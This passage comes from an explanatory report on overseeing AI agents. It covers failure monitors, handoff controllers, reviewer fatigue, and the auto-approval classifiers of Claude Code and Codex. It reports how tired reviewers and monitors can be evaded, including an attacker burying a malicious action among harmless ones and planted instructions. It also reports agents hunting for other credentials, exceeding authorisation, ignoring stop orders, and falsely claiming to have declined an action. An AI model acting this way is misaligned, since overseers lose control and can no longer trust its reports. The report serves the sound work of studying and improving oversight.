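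### Fewer handoffs and more successes

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the planner with GPT-5.4 and tested the controllers on 300 new household tasks. A controller could now act after every step, and each step carried a penalty of 0.01.

| Policy | Handed off | Quit | Succeeded | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always continue** | 0% | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| **Always hand off** | 100% | 0% | 40% | −0.391 |
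| **Quit at the first decision** | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |
| **Controller based on the failure score** | 48% | 27% | 37% | −0.146 |
| **Controller trained on branches** | 35% | 28% | 45% | 0.020 |

The controller trained on branches handed off less often than the one based on the failure score but succeeded more often. Its average result was better in all six groups of 50 tasks. Its lead over always handing off is less certain, because a five-point difference in success on 300 tasks could be due to chance.

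The average result is also barely better than quitting every task immediately. This is because the scoring subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success, so a controller gains a lot by giving up on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from quitting the right runs.

### When the failure score is enough

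The gain was smaller on other benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. It fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K's mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA's questions, where the true gain could be zero.

On GSM8K and HotpotQA, intervening only meant having the same model work out its answer again with a tool. The richer controller may have gained little there because a second attempt rarely helps, so its timing hardly matters, or because the failure score already contains most of the information needed to decide whether to intervene. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers replaced the second attempt with the correct answer and retrained the controllers. The richer controller's gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, which suggests that weak help had limited it there. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052,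 so the failure score probably already contained most of the needed information.

If intervening always succeeds, the overseer can decide whether to intervene from the failure probability *p* alone. In this test, a correct answer was worth 1, a wrong one −0.5, and intervening subtracted 0.1. Continuing was therefore worth 1 − 1.5*p* on average and a successful intervention 0.9, so the overseer should intervene whenever *p* is above 1/15. Knowing *p* was also enough in the original payments example, because stopping the run before its last step always prevented the harm.

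### Accurate predictions that made agents worse

An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a failing example a higher score than a successful one, was 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context.

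The agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded on 64% of HotpotQA questions without these interventions and on at most 38.5% with them. Qwen-3-8B's success rate fell by at least two points, and GLM-4.7's at best stayed the same. All the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already right. For example, one question was which "Roseanne" star is in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but the interventions set off a series of searches, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

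Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so intervention should help slightly. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best reliable improvement was from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot predicted the right direction, but it had only about five successes per 50 tasks from which to estimate *d*.

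Better prediction would have helped only a little on HotpotQA. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added four to eight points.

A monitor may also have a high AUROC only because it distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that solved one coding task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but within either task its AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing. When they compared attempts at the same task, early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. In their simulations on one benchmark, stopping runs to save computation became worthwhile at an AUROC of about 0.84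 to 0.93. A weaker monitor could still be worthwhile if a miss did 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but an overseer should know whether the monitor's score describes the run or just the task.

Different responses to the same alarms can lead to different success rates. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding runs that a monitor predicted would fail. Restarting them from scratch raised the agent's overall success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. Restarting them with the option of reusing the earlier edits raised it to 71.8%, but also used more computation.

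Canale and Soulis (*ReplayRCA*, 2026) found a similar difference between five models that supervised agents in a simulated back office. Each supervisor could replace one pending action per run, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. All five intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of the 25 good ones. But their replacements raised the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with replaying the original action.

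GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest effect. When it was shown the same runs in full and told they had failed, its corrections added 45.2 points. During live runs, it often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. Skill at explaining past failures may not carry over to live decisions, so an overseer should test a supervisor on live decisions before choosing it.

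### The same risk before and after the point of no return

Some actions in ALFWorld can make a task impossible, but the damage ends with the simulation. The following invented example applies the idea to lasting harm. An agent is preparing supplier payments, and the probability that they will go to the wrong people is again 0.82. Finishing a correct run is worth 1, halting a run is worth 0, and making a wrong payment is worth −50.

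Before the payments are sent, the overseer has four options, including pausing and handing off. Pausing carries a penalty of 0.1 and lets a person check the payments, releasing correct ones and cancelling wrong ones. Handing off carries a penalty of 0.3 and passes the task to the stronger agent, which prepares the payments correctly 90% of the time and otherwise stops without paying. After the payments are sent, the agent still has to send receipts before the run counts as finished, but nothing can bring the money back.

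| Action | Value before the payments leave | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | −40.82 | −40.82 |
| **Pause for a check** | 0.08 | −40.92 |
| **Hand off** | 0.60 | −41.12 |
| **Halt** | 0 | −41.00 |

The risk and the value of continuing are the same in both columns, but the advantage of a handoff falls from 41.42 to −0.30. Before the payments leave, the failure score is enough to rule out continuing, which matters much more than choosing the best of the other three actions. After they leave, the score is just as high, but stepping in only makes the outcome worse.

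For harm of this kind, a monitor therefore has to estimate both how likely the harm is and whether a response can still work. The second column also depends on the harm being all-or-nothing. If a check after the payments had left could recover even a tenth of the expected loss, it would be worth 4.1 more than in the table, and pausing would again be the best action.

### Why a live system can't be branched

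To measure these values by prefix branching, a company would have to send the payments in one branch, return to the moment before, and withhold them in another. It can do this in a simulation but not with a real bank. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists irreversible operations, hidden state and outside services that change as limits on this kind of replay. A transcript alone doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the situation.

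Better tools can extend replay to more systems. The prototype in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives each branch its own copy of the files, but abandoning a branch doesn't undo anything it did over the network. The paper suggests holding back outside actions until one branch wins. That would prevent harm from the losing branches, but the overseer couldn't see how the outside world would have responded. *Planarian* (2026) restores the affected state of remote services along with local files, but it can't reverse a disclosure.

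A controller trained on branches in a sandbox might not work as well with real banks and customers. A live pilot like that of Vasudev and colleagues would avoid this problem, but the company would have to let some runs cause the harm.

A safer way to learn part of the answer would be to choose at random between a pause and a halt whenever an alarm goes off before an irreversible step. Over many runs, the results would show which response works better. They would not show whether either works better than letting the agent continue unchecked, because every flagged run would be paused or halted.

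## Who gives the order to stop: reviewers, classifiers and the agent itself

A person, a second program that judges each action, or the agent itself has to decide whether to pause or halt a flagged run, often thousands of times a day.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a filter that gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. The probability that the person catches a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review is

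r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions skip review, but the reviewer has to read more harmless ones and is more tired by the time a dangerous one arrives. Turan applied the formula to 125 deliberately difficult actions, two-thirds of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block.

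| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| **25** | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| **50** | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that this result comes from a model, not a study of people. The benefit of reviewing less follows from his assumption that reviewers get worse with every review after the first C. It also depends on the order in which actions are reviewed. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, any extra reviews would come last and could not weaken the earlier ones, so under this formula reviewing more would never be less safe. The reviewer can't do this when an agent waits for each approval, because the agent proposes its actions one at a time.

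An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with C at 25, the attack got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the filter sent only 26%, the attack didn't get through until there were about 100 harmless actions. After 250, it got through about 80% of the time with either filter.

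Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did.

### When an agent should ask

An agent can save the reviewer's time by looking for an answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider several agents that share one person, who is free in any given period with probability *a*. One agent is buying supplies and doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. The answer may be in earlier orders. If the agent has already asked and the manager is busy, another search is worthwhile when

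q × (η + w/a) > c

Here *q* is the probability that the search succeeds and *c* is the cost of searching. A successful search avoids both the manager's answer, which costs η, and an average wait of 1/*a* periods, which costs *w* per period.

If *w* and η are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agent should keep searching while *q* is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, *q* starts at 30%. It falls to 4.3% after four failed searches and 2.2% after five, so the agent should give up after the fifth.

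How soon the agent should ask the manager depends on the penalty for interrupting them. With the same numbers, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

Wang and colleagues show that it can be better for an agent with other work to do to ask sooner, because the manager can answer while the agent works. An agent that will need approval for an irreversible step could request it early, while it still has reversible work to finish. But Wang and colleagues assume that the manager's answers are always correct. If reviewers tire as Turan assumes, each question makes later answers less reliable, which is a reason to ask less often.

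### Auto mode in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Auto mode replaces most of them with automatic checks, in this order:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's own rules permit. It ignores rules so broad that they would allow any code to run.
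2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those later.
3. For everything else, a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If that verdict is to block, the same model looks again and reasons step by step.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.

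Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick verdict only** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both verdicts** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

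The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

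Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a run with 100 checked actions would have a one in three chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Here the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm, but the rate would be a serious problem if every alarm ended the run.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't use explanations to influence its decision for the worse, and instructions planted in the results can't reach it. In one case the classifier should block, an agent searched configuration files for other tokens after a login error, much as in the PocketOS run.

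### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| **Testers** | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
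| **Auto mode** | 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) |
| **At least one of the two** | 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) |

Requiring a tester's approval on top of auto mode would therefore have stopped only six more commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people protecting their own data would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

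The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with reviewers tiring, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The low starting figure matters more than the drop, because Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire.

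Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

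### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides on those requests. In an example from inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the main agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so the user had three interruptions instead of 720.

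OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent did more than it should, such as sending data somewhere by mistake or making an irreversible change. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% on unauthorised actions, which were real. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent, and that it can't see harm an agent does inside the sandbox.

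It also approved 99.1% of real requests, a higher share than people using Claude Code approved. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it measured what people did when the command was dangerous.

### Agents that quit

An agent could also stop itself. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), with 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important. For instance, an agent has to give Alice Smith delivery access to a building but can't be sure which Alice Smith the user means.

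In one experiment, adding to the agent's instructions that it could quit raised its average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding that it must quit whenever it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by just 0.03.

| Model, told when it must quit | Runs in which it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
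| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| **GPT-4o** | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| **GPT-5** | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The small average loss in helpfulness is partly misleading. Helpfulness fell by 0.10 among the six proprietary models, which had the largest safety gains. The open-weight models quit less and became slightly more helpful on average, which made the overall average loss smaller. Most models also scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so quitting could not lower their scores much. Since every scenario contained a risk, the test doesn't show how often these instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

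### Halts that become necessary partway

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, measured both needless stops and failures to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and an agent should complete one and decline or ask about the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59% of the tasks where they should have held back. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse.

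In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started, for example when a file and the official register list different versions as current. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to stop in these tasks, they had already seen the reason. More information would not have helped those agents, but a separate monitor reading the same results might have stopped them. Anthropic's classifier couldn't do this because it doesn't read results. OpenAI's reviewing agent does read them, which also exposes it to instructions planted there.

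Some agents recognised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have declined. An overseer who read only the agent's final message would think nothing had happened. The agents were also no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only asked for a report.

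Letting an agent quit is useful as an extra safeguard but not as the only one, because a hijacked agent has no reason to quit and many agents keep working even after an explicit order to stop.

### Twenty reviews for 200 flagged actions

Suppose a monitor flags 200 actions a day, and one person can review 20 of them carefully. The agents wait for each review, and all the numbers are invented:

| Flagged action | Number | Chance that it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost that a review can prevent |
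|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overwriting a file that has a backup** | 150 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Sending a receipt for a payment that has left** | 30 | 10% | 50 | 0 |
| **Preparing a payment that leaves at the next step** | 20 | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |

The file changes are the most likely to be wrong, and reviewing 20 of them prevents an expected loss of 20 × 0.3 = 6. Ranking actions by probability times loss puts the receipts first, at 5 each, but reviewing them prevents nothing because the money has already gone. Reviewing the 20 payments at their last reversible step prevents an expected loss of 20 × 2.5 = 50, even though the payments are the least likely to be wrong.

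The person could also try to review all 200. If they tire as Turan's formula describes, with C = 20, and the actions arrive in random order, they will catch about 36% of the mistakes. The preventable costs add up to 150 × 0.3 + 20 × 2.5 = 95, so reviewing everything prevents about 34. That is much better than reviewing 20 file changes, but worse than reviewing only the payments.

The payments remain the best use of the reviews as long as more than 0.6% of them are wrong, since 0.006 × 50 = 0.3. But the result assumes the overseer knows which step is the last reversible one, which depends on accurate labels for the agent's tools. It also assumes the reviewer catches every mistake. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would prevent about 7. With 40 payments a day, the overseer could group them into 20 batches, but the reviewer would have to read twice as much each time.

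A company could assign a cost to each review instead of setting a daily limit. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) adds up the cost of each decision sent to a person and each error the agent makes when it decides alone. If a review cost 1 in the example, the company should review every payment and none of the file changes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team sets its limit by results, looking for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. This makes sense for code that the team can change back, but if the harm is rare and irreversible, the team might not learn that it had cut review too far until the harm had happened.

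### Approval before every irreversible action

Some people want a person to approve every irreversible action, as Waghmare and Sufi do for the tools they label R4. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real unauthorised actions, which supports this view, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who use auto mode for most work but make exceptions. One at the software company Gusto checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Another, at Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These examples show what careful users prefer, but they don't measure how many mistakes those users catch.

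Others argue that frequent requests train people to approve without reading. Besides the experiment with testers, they can point to users who turn the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. A strict approval rule can therefore protect a company less than a looser one that people keep switched on.

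Much of this disagreement is about how many approval requests the rule would produce. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample, and even Waghmare and Sufi's session rule, which also covers possible leaks, averaged fewer than two approvals per harmless run. A developer with several agents would still see many requests a day, but far fewer than if every command needed approval.

Fewer requests would not be enough if people approved them just as carelessly. The testers' 17% early in a session is discouraging, but most requests in that experiment were routine. People may pay more attention if a request appears only before something irreversible and explains what they could lose. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than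 danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan still can't replace a later check, because it can't include what the agent will discover while working.

The two positions are compatible if a classifier handles routine actions and a person approves a short list of irreversible ones. Claude Code already works partly like this. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it never automatically approves a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, unless the user has turned off that protection in the mode that skips permission checks. Repeating the experiment with requests only before irreversible actions would show whether people read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.
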